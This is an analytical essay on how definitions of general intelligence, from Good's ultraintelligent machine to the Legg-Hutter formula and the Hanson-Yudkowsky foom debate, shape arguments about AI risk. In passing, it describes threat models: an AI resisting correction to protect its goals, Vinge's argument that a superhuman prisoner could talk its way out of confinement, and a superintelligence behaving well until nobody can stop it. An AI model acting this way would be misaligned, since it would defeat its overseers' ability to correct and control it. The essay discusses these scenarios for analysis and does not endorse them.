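# How definitions of general intelligence have shaped disagreements about AI risk

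## What a definition of general intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at about human level or better. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, which is built for, or competent at, one task or a small family of tasks. The term AGI dates from 1997 and spread among computer scientists in the 2000s. Several large companies now name AGI as their goal, and it is the first step in a well-known argument that AI could escape human control.

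People who use the term "general intelligence" disagree about how wide a system's range must be and how well it must perform. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) estimated that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. They can also agree that AGI is ten years off while expecting quite different machines. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call this false agreement an "illusion of consensus" in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*.

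### The choices inside a definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide what to measure. Breadth is the obvious candidate, since "general" suggests it, but breadth can mean several things. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight notions of generality in machine-learning research, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle, and whether it copes with material absent from its training.

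How well a system performs is separate from how many kinds of task it can attempt. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person but can do almost nothing else. The chatbots of 2023 would attempt nearly any written task and did many of them badly. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore put performance and generality on separate axes of a grid. They class AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shape of proteins, as superhuman narrow AI, and ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level for general systems. (They put the calculator under "No AI" because they don't count it as AI, even though its arithmetic is superhuman.) The distinction matters because progress in one is poor evidence of progress in the other, as with a chess program that beats every human player but may be no closer to writing a letter.

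The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how readily a system learns new tasks, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it has had. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that definitions of this type have a built-in metric, speed of adaptation, whereas performance-based definitions tend to lead to an ever-growing list of tests.

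OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition also includes autonomy, the degree to which a system works without a person directing it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) takes no position on whether AGI must be autonomous and objects only to definitions that leave this open, because a judge then cannot know whether work done under constant prompting counts.

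A definition that refers to "human level" also has to specify which humans a system is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a "well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who already have the skill in question. The choice can greatly change how a system is rated. For example, a program that translates Portuguese as well as a middling translator is at the 50th percentile of translators but far above the median adult, who cannot translate Portuguese at all.

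Even specialists can confuse different human baselines. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define "AGI" as median human level on most cognitive tasks and equate this with the "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues. But Competent AGI is defined relative to the median skilled adult, and the two baselines differ on any skill that most people lack. Genewein and colleagues do recognize that the human baseline rises as better tools make people more capable. For superintelligence, they fix the baseline by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

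Last, a definition can be based on what a system is able to do or on what people use it for. Morris and colleagues argue for ability, since law or custom may keep a capable system out of a job it could do. A definition based on jobs replaced is easier to check against statistics, but a system can meet it only after it has replaced workers. People worried about danger before deployment will want to know sooner, and will have to build good tests of ability to find out.

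### The standard risk argument

These choices would matter less if so much did not hang on the word. The best-known argument for losing control of AI runs roughly like this:

1. Developers build an AI system with general ability at about human level.
2. The system can do AI research, so it helps to build better AI, which in turn helps more. This is recursive self-improvement.
3. The process continues until AI greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. This is superintelligence.
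4. The superintelligence pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and humans cannot regain control.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives two premises behind step 4. The first is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. The second is that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running, gather resources and protect the goal from change, so it may resist correction.

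Step 1 depends wholly on the definition, because nobody can tell whether anyone has taken that step until somebody specifies which tasks to test, which humans to compare against and what score to require.

Step 2 also depends on the definition, though less obviously. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that matches the median adult on most cognitive tasks. The median adult cannot do AI research, so such a system need not be able to do it either, and step 2 does not follow from step 1. They do expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, and AI research may be one of them, but that is a forecast, not part of the definition. If AGI instead means expert performance in every kind of intellectual work, step 2 looks much more plausible, but step 1 becomes much harder to reach. An argument that uses the weaker definition in step 1 and the stronger one in step 2 is invalid. Hendrycks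 and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can do all of AI research and development without human input. They allow that it could arrive before or after AGI.

Step 3 assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this assumption explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). For simplicity, he supposes that some measure assigns a value to every system, and he describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Another philosopher, Massimo Pigliucci, had complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers, in a talk, "consistently refused to define" his terms. The paper does define them, though nobody can measure how far a genius is beyond a mouse. Step 3 could also come about without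 step 2. Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as only one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside more computing power, new methods and large collectives of AI agents.

Step 4 depends least on the word "general". It depends more on the system's goals and on particular abilities, such as planning, persuasion and finding unknown weaknesses in computer systems. Researchers can test many of these abilities separately. A critic who shows that "general intelligence" is a muddled notion has therefore undermined the wording of the argument, but may not have shown that the danger is any smaller. Some routes to catastrophe don't involve this sequence of steps at all. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, treat accidents and misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, as a separate path.

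### Claims that can fail

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific claim. Aguilera Briones points out that no result can refute a definition, because a definition is not a hypothesis about the world. But a definition can state conditions under which competent judges would agree that a system passes or fails. Such a definition is called operational, and claims about AGI need one to be falsifiable.

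A prediction that AGI will arrive needs a deadline as well as a definition to be testable. "AGI will arrive one day" can never be proved wrong, because AGI could always arrive later. "AGI will arrive by 2035" can be, provided somebody can check on 1 January 2036 whether it has. A single machine could refute the sceptic's claim that "machines will never have general intelligence", but only if the sceptic has said beforehand what the machine would have to do.

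### Banning the word

No amount of evidence would settle some disagreements about AGI, because they are only about what the term means. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of a term and this is the only reason they seem to disagree about the world. His opening case comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and bystanders argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. Their argument ends once they see that he does if "going round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

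Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination" for telling whether a dispute is verbal. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree on that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute has substance and they can argue about that sentence instead; otherwise it was verbal. He allows an exception for very basic terms, perhaps "good", because without them people may be unable to say what they disagree about. When the dispute is over what something is, he suggests giving each party's meaning its own label, say AGI-1 and AGI-2, and asking whether the parties disagree about either.

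Suppose one researcher says that AGI has arrived and another says that it is twenty years off. If they restate their views without the term "AGI", they may find that they agree about what present systems can do and what will come next, in which case they were arguing about a label. Or they may find that one expects AI to replace most AI researchers by 2030 and the other does not, which is a real disagreement that using the term had obscured. Many disputes are probably a mixture of the two, which Chalmers calls partly verbal.

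The test has limits. Chalmers himself says that words matter in laws and contracts. If a contract depends on the arrival of AGI, the parties cannot ignore the question of what AGI is. Calling a dispute merely verbal can also be a lazy way to dismiss it. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that anyone who says this of a careful philosophical debate bears a heavy burden of proof.

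### Four ways to make a claim hard to test

A substantive dispute can still make no progress if one side makes a claim that the other cannot check. Definitions cause this problem in at least four ways. This list is the report's own, and it applies to both risk advocates and sceptics.

1. Nobody states the threshold. OpenAI's charter leaves it unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes. A sceptic who says that a system lacks "real" understanding, and names nothing that real understanding would enable it to do, commits the same fault.

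2. Somebody changes the threshold after seeing a result. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI shift as machines master tasks once thought to require human intellect. The bar can also drop. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, recalls that common definitions lost their physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. Revision can be honest. Aguilera Briones accepts it if there is a record of the change and the new rule applies only to later results.

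3. The definition already contains the conclusion. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities, and noted that designing machines is one of these. That it could design better machines then follows almost from the definition. Whether anyone can build it, and how fast improvement would go, does not. On the other side, the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", since no single type of intelligence can do everything. If "general" means that, AGI is impossible by definition, and the question of whether a machine could match people across the things people do is still open.

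4. The only decisive test comes after the predicted disaster. If a superintelligence would behave well until nobody could stop it, the event that confirms the warning also makes it useless. The reassurance that people will always notice in time has the same form, because only a failure to notice would refute it. Either side can repair its claim by naming smaller signs to look for in weaker systems.

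### One system, four verdicts

A hypothetical AI system shows how much can depend on the definition of general intelligence. The system is superb at mathematics, average at writing, and about as good as the median adult at most other cognitive tasks. It cannot retain what it learns on the job from one day to the next, and in half of all occupations it costs more than the worker it would replace. One of the four definitions below is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers. Aguilera Briones describes HLMI as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

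| Definition | Does the system qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Median human level on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Yes | "Most" leaves room for one bad gap |
| A well-educated adult's abilities in ten equally weighted domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Zero for long-term memory storage caps the score at 90%, and AGI requires 100% |
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | No | Its price in half of occupations is enough to rule it out |
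| Efficiency at acquiring new skills (Chollet) | No verdict | The definition yields a degree, with no pass mark |

The "yes" could easily change. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality, so the forgetting might well disqualify the system under their version of the median standard. The price objection may not last either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If computing were its only cost, a system four times as expensive as a worker would reach the same price in about a year, with no change in what it can do. The score of 90% would mislead anyone who saw only the total. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss almost this case, compare it to "amnesia", and recommend publishing the whole profile.

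If two people accept every fact about this system and stop using the term "AGI", their dispute over whether it is AGI disappears. They may still disagree about whether ten thousand copies of a brilliant mathematician who forgets everything overnight, supplied with good notes, could speed up AI research enough to build their own successor. They can state that question and partly test it without defining AGI, and step 2 of the risk argument depends on the answer.

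## Naming and formalising AGI, 1965 to 2007

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument for an intelligence explosion began with Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and guessed that the first would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". His argument starts from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine and has five steps.

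1. An ultraintelligent machine, M1, far outdoes every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So M1 is far better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed M1, so M1 can design a machine better than itself, M2.
5. M2 is a better designer again and can produce M3, and so on.

Step 3 follows from the definition if design counts as an intellectual activity, which few would dispute. Step 4 also requires room for improvement. If M1 were already close to the best possible machine, its greater skill would only let it reach the same design faster. Step 5 requires a further assumption about how good a designer M2 will be, because the definition only compares M1 with people.

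Chalmers calls the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's definition can be met whether or not this thesis holds, but the results differ greatly. If it holds and every generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. If it fails and the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point.

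The percentages depend on the scale. Chalmers points out that an argument that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. He therefore offers a version without the word "intelligence". It needs one ability that can be used to increase itself, perhaps programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Researchers can at least try to measure whether better programmers build better programming systems, and whether those systems also get better at science or at making weapons.

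Some critics dispute only the growth, not the definition. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he argues that even exponential growth can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years. He also cites economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving on schedule only because the industry used far more labour and capital. A defender of Good can reply that machines which do research would supply that labour, so the figures are relevant to step 5 but don't settle it. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated much the same question in 2008.

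### Forecasts of superhuman intelligence

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the intelligence explosion its popular name, the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave fixed dates because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this kind of claim for thirty years. Good had thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but this did not happen. Vinge also wrote that if the Singularity never came, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and nothing would ever "wake up".

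Vinge's forecast is weakest in how it defines the event. He thought it could come through intelligent computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He also thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If test scores were the threshold, someone had probably crossed it by 1993. He plainly meant something more, but he gave no test for it. Unless the event is as dramatic as he expected, people could still argue in 2031 about whether he was right.

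Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. His argument that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up assumes only the weak kind. He reasoned that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers could surely, over years of his own time, come up with helpful-looking advice that would also set him free.

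Vinge also quotes the end of Good's best-known sentence, which Chalmers leaves out. There Good says the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Docility is a separate condition that Good's definition makes neither likely nor unlikely. Vinge thought it unlikely, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

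The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a definition closer to the one most people now use. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people "in practically every field", and he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. "Practically every" allows a few gaps, which Good's definition does not. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things, such as holding a conversation, worse than one person can. Sceptics who say that corporations have been superintelligences for centuries are therefore using a different definition.

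To put a date on superintelligence, Bostrom had to estimate something measurable, so he put the brain's computing power at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. He expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005. Bostrom reported this in a postscript, where he also wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. His hardware forecast was testable and correct, but it was weak evidence about superintelligence, which he had defined by ability rather than operations per second. In 2008 he explained that he had only outlined the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability below 50%.

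### Seed AI

Good, Vinge and Bostrom placed the start of the feedback loop at human-level intelligence or above. Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI could destroy humanity, thought it could start much lower. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would keep improving itself until it ran out of hardware or was clever enough to develop nanotechnology.

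In 1999 Yudkowsky told someone who had mocked the idea of seed AI as a "self aware nemesis of humanity" that he was certainly not worrying about that. Two years later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features he thought an AI would need to be benevolent. He could use the term "seed AI" in both periods because it describes a mechanism without specifying the machine's aims.

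A seed AI needs only one skill, AI design. In principle, recursive self-improvement could therefore begin before any machine meets any definition of AGI, so showing that AGI is far off does not rule it out. Chalmers also allows for this, though he doubts that a system far below human level could start the process.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, expected a successful project to begin with a "complete but imbecilic mind" and develop it from there. On this view, generality depends on having the right parts working together, and has little to do with how many tasks the system does well. This makes it hard to test whether a system is general. An imbecilic general mind would lose to a chess program at chess and to a diagnostic program at diagnosis, so an observer could not tell from its scores that it was general. The observer would have to trust a theory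 about which parts a mind requires, at least until the machine began to improve.

The term "self-improvement" was already ambiguous. In a message about milestones for seed AI, Yudkowsky distinguished weak self-improvement, which is simply learning, from strong self-improvement, in which a system deliberately changes its own thinking or source code. A spam filter that adapts to its owner's mail improves itself in the weak sense, so "AI already improves itself" can be true without being evidence of an intelligence explosion. He also warned against assuming exponential growth, because progress might be slower than that early on and faster later. The caution is reasonable, but it means that slow early progress would not count as evidence against his view.

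### Two coinages of "AGI"

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The definition does not require them to be conscious or resemble a brain.

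Gubrud's risk argument depends on the last feature. People limit the pace of an arms race because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being forced into senseless wars. Machines that can replace them everywhere remove that limit. A fully automated production system can also build more production systems, so a country's arsenal can grow by doubling, and a rival that starts one doubling late has half the weapons. Each side therefore has a strong reason to start building before the other, and perhaps to attack first.

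Gubrud's war machine is dangerous even if it never disobeys, because commanders can order it into action "without delay or resistance". He discusses the Singularity and the fear that machines will escape control, but finds a technology at war with itself more frightening. His definition is easier to check than Good's, since somebody could list the jobs in a mine, a factory and an army and test the system on each. The definition resembles the employment test that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005.

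Hardly anyone picked up the phrase, and a second group coined it independently a few years later. In 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel later recalled that he thought "Real AI" was too provocative and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

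In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming a body of research that had never had a name. They described an AGI, "loosely speaking", as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and as able to solve "a variety of complex problems" in different settings and to learn how to handle others that were unknown to it when it was created.

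The name "AGI" was meant to set a small group of researchers apart from both narrow AI and pure theory. Narrow AI then made up most of the field and produced programs for tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars, while pure theory had no plan for building anything. Goertzel and Pennachin opened with a complaint from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", and they hoped to recruit others to join them. At this stage, "AGI" referred to a research programme as much as to a kind of machine.

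The editors considered "human-level intelligence" and rejected it, because people are good at some things and bad at others and a machine may be built quite unlike a person. The objection was sensible, but in dropping the term they lost the one comparison that could have shown when the goal had been reached, and they set no threshold in its place. The phrases "a reasonable degree" and "a variety" could describe almost anything, and the editors admitted that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term". The serious forecasts they had heard from people who thought such machines possible ranged from five years to centuries and were not based on a common test.

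They also conceded that human intelligence "is not all that general", since much of it is for seeing, moving and dealing with other people. By "general" they meant wide-ranging, and they never required a machine that could do everything, so Gopnik's objection that general intelligence does not exist would not have troubled them much.

### Universal intelligence

Goertzel and Pennachin thought that one of their contributors had come closer to an exact definition. Marcus Hutter had described AIXI, an idealised agent that would learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate, if only it had unlimited computing power. Legg became Hutter's doctoral student, and in 2007 the two of them published *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, which gathers some 70 definitions from psychologists, AI researchers and dictionaries. They boiled these down to one sentence: intelligence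 measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence*, published the same year, they turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen so far and picks its next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game is an environment, and so is a maze.
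- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on some chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that takes 5 bits has a weight of 1/32 and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024.
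- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula adds up the reward an agent would earn in every environment that a computer could generate, giving simpler environments more weight. It covers breadth and performance in a single number and makes no reference to human beings. With the usual way of encoding programs, the weights add up to less than 1, so no score can reach 1. A superintelligence could therefore score a hundred times as high as a person only if people score below 0.01.

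The definition is completely precise, but it cannot be applied directly. Nobody can calculate the number exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness estimated it for some simple agents by running them in randomly sampled environments.

The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. A program that sorts a list takes one short line in a language with a built-in sorting command and many lines in a language without one. Similarly, an environment can be simple on one reference machine and complicated on another. Suppose one agent, Ada, earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, while another, Ben, earns 0.3 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game. Machine P has a built-in command for mazes, so describing the maze takes 2 bits and describing the card game takes 5. Machine Q has a built-in command for card games instead, so the maze takes 5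 bits and the card game takes 2.

| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Ada's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.231 | 0.100 |
| Q | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.078 | 0.209 |

Ada is more than twice as intelligent as Ben on P, but less than half as intelligent on Q, even though neither agent has changed. The full formula also includes every other environment, but the ranking still reverses if the two agents do equally well in all of those.

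By a standard theorem, the lengths that two reference machines assign differ by at most a constant number of bits, whatever the environment. The constant hardly matters for very long programs, but short programs receive most of the weight, and a difference of only 3 bits, as in the example, changes an environment's weight eightfold.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how heavily scores on the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any agent that a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as you like to the maximum. For an agent that never does anything, this could be a machine whose shortest program generates a world that rewards the agent well while it stays still and never again once it moves. That world dominates the sum, so the idle agent scores close to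 the maximum. AIXI, which Hutter had designed to be optimal, can score close to the minimum on other machines. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". One remedy would be to require a natural reference machine, but they describe the choice of machine as a big open question.

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does. "Better at everything" therefore makes sense only for a limited list of things. Good's list was the intellectual activities of human beings, and a machine that beats its rivals at all of them comes out ahead however they are weighted. Legg and Hutter removed the reference to people, and with it the limit that this comparison needs.

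### Intelligence without aims

Universal intelligence suited arguments about risk because it measures how well an agent gets what its environment rewards, whatever that is. The formula includes environments that reward curing diseases, spreading them, or counting blades of grass. A high score is therefore no evidence that the agent would choose anything worthwhile if left to itself.

Older usage did not clearly separate intelligence from good values. Bostrom's 1998 definition includes "general wisdom", and most people would hesitate to call somebody wise who wanted to destroy the world. A sceptic can therefore easily reply to the risk argument that a machine that intelligent would know better. This reply fails under Legg and Hutter's definition, which allows an extremely intelligent machine to have terrible or pointless goals. The definition does not make such a machine likely. Somebody may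 still believe that machines will acquire decent values as they learn about the world, but this is now a prediction about how machines develop, and it needs evidence, as does the claim that they will acquire dangerous values.

Legg and Hutter's measure also fits the risk argument imperfectly, because it rewards an agent for pursuing whatever goal the environment sets, while the risk argument concerns a machine that pursues its own goal regardless of what its makers intended. A machine whose only goal was to collect stamps, and which ignored every reward on offer, would score badly in most environments, even if it were brilliant at getting stamps. It would score well only if it pursued the rewards anyway, for instance because it expected a high score to bring it more freedom and eventually more stamps.

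## The dispute over an intelligence explosion, 2008 to 2014

Legg and Hutter's formula treats intelligence as a single quantity. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about whether a machine could quickly raise its own level of intelligence. They debated again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the whole exchange. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in an AI's power.

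Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented impact, and that somebody should already be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%. They could state this disagreement without the word "intelligence", so by Chalmers's test it was not merely verbal. But each man's idea of what intelligence is strongly influenced his estimate.

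### One power or many tools

Yudkowsky described a mind's power as its ability to "hit small targets in a large search space". Almost every way of rearranging a car's atoms gives something useless for transport, so an engineer who produces a working car has hit a very small target. Evolution does the same when it produces a cat. On this view, the same ability produces cars, chess victories and scientific theories, and it can also be applied to designing a better mind.

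He thought that this last target had been out of reach throughout history. Brains did not redesign the evolutionary process that improved them, and scientists could add to knowledge but not rewrite their own neurons. An AI that rewrites its own code would create a feedback loop, in which each improvement could help it make the next. He compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest gets the same $10 every year, while one who reinvests it gets compound growth. He thought such simple equations gave a reason not to extend old trends, but could not describe a real AI. He expected a system with this loop to either stall or explode, because growth at a pace that people could follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

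Yudkowsky's example of stalling was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It modified its own rules of thumb, got somewhat better at modifying them, and then stopped improving. Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, and he went on to build Cyc, a huge store of commonsense knowledge entered by hand. Hanson found this plausible. If a mind is mostly a large stock of separately acquired tools and content, no single change to its design can improve all of it at once. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc's knowledge was fake, and that a mind's intelligence comes from its capacity to learn, however little it knows at the start.

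The large language models of the 2020s partly support both sides. They depend on enormous amounts of content and computing power, which Hanson had said would matter most, but they acquire that content through a general learning method rather than having people enter it by hand.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also measured growth differently. In describing the history of life, Hanson tracked population and resource use, while Yudkowsky tracked the quality of designs. Yudkowsky imagined a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but burns 10% more energy. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, there may be fewer of these wolves, so design quality rises while population falls. Hanson estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty factors of ten, measured in something like economic product, to take over the world. Yudkowsky, who did not say what he was measuring, answered that it would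 need two to six factors of ten to get from the critical point to molecular nanotechnology, and some more after that.

### Could one project overtake the world?

Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion to happen within one project and take weeks or hours, though he said his argument would hold equally well if it took two years. He thought the resulting AI could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

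Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to improve a set of tools in secret by using them on one another, until it can dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart set out a plan for computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His ideas were right and years early, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding makes the same point about technology in general, arguing that people already use the newest tools to build the next ones and that any new tool joins an enormous existing stock.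 Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains.

As Haggstrom (2013) explains, Hanson expected software copies of human brains to transform the labour market and the whole economy, and he thought the world economy might then double in between a month and a year. But he doubted that one project could keep the gains to itself. He counted three earlier jumps in the growth rate, from the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and argued that each had spread its gains more widely than the last. Three cases are a small sample, and Hanson called the evidence weak, but Yudkowsky had only two preferred precedents, the origin of life and the origin of human minds.

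Yudkowsky and Hanson could each easily fit the contrast between humans and chimpanzees to his own theory. Human brains are about three times the size expected of a primate with a human body, and humans dominate the planet. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that modest changes to a mind's design can bring vast power. Hanson credited culture, which brings little benefit until a species can pass on enough of it for insights to accumulate. On his account, an AI that shared a culture with its rivals would not have the head start that humans had over chimpanzees.

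The motion for the 2011 debate was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. It was an unusually good motion because people could in principle check it after such an explosion without measuring anyone's intelligence. The audience voted 45 for and 40 against before the debate, and 32 for and 33 against after it, with many more people undecided than before.

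### The charge of "betterness"

In *The Betterness Explosion*, Hanson (2011) asked what would happen if someone discovered a grand theory of betterness. This person would use it to improve their health, their jokes, their business and the theory itself, and might soon rule the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" describes what people want and has no laws of its own. Hanson argued that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. An intelligent thing has many useful abilities, and there is usually no quick way to improve them all.

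*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to this type of objection by arguing that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother means that he would win at weightlifting, boxing and so on, and requires no hidden essence of strength. The post argues that "intelligence" is respectable in the same way, and that this is enough to make an intelligence explosion a coherent idea.

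The reply supports treating intelligence as a coherent concept, but that is not enough to predict an intelligence explosion, since strength is also a coherent concept and nobody expects a strength explosion. Yudkowsky's argument requires a change that improves many mental abilities together, including the ability to find the next such change. He pointed out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Hanson answered that this correlation could come from general brain chemistry or from clever people marrying each other, so it need not reveal a design feature that a machine could copy.

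Hanson allowed one exception. If something impairs a mind generally, as a drug might, removing it can improve many abilities at once. Human neurons signal at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so the exception may be large. But Hanson wrote after the 2011 debate that every AI team would have the advantages of silicon, so those advantages would give no team a lead.

The charge also does not address the narrower idea behind seed AI, that skill at building AI could be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky still defended this idea in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It requires an account of how skill at AI design turns into power over the rest of the world, but not a theory of the mind as a whole.

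### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers put the case for superintelligence into numbered steps in his 2010 paper. He used "AI" for machines of at least human level, "AI+" for machines beyond the cleverest human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. In outline:

1. There will be AI before long, which he took to mean within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
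4. So there will be AI++.

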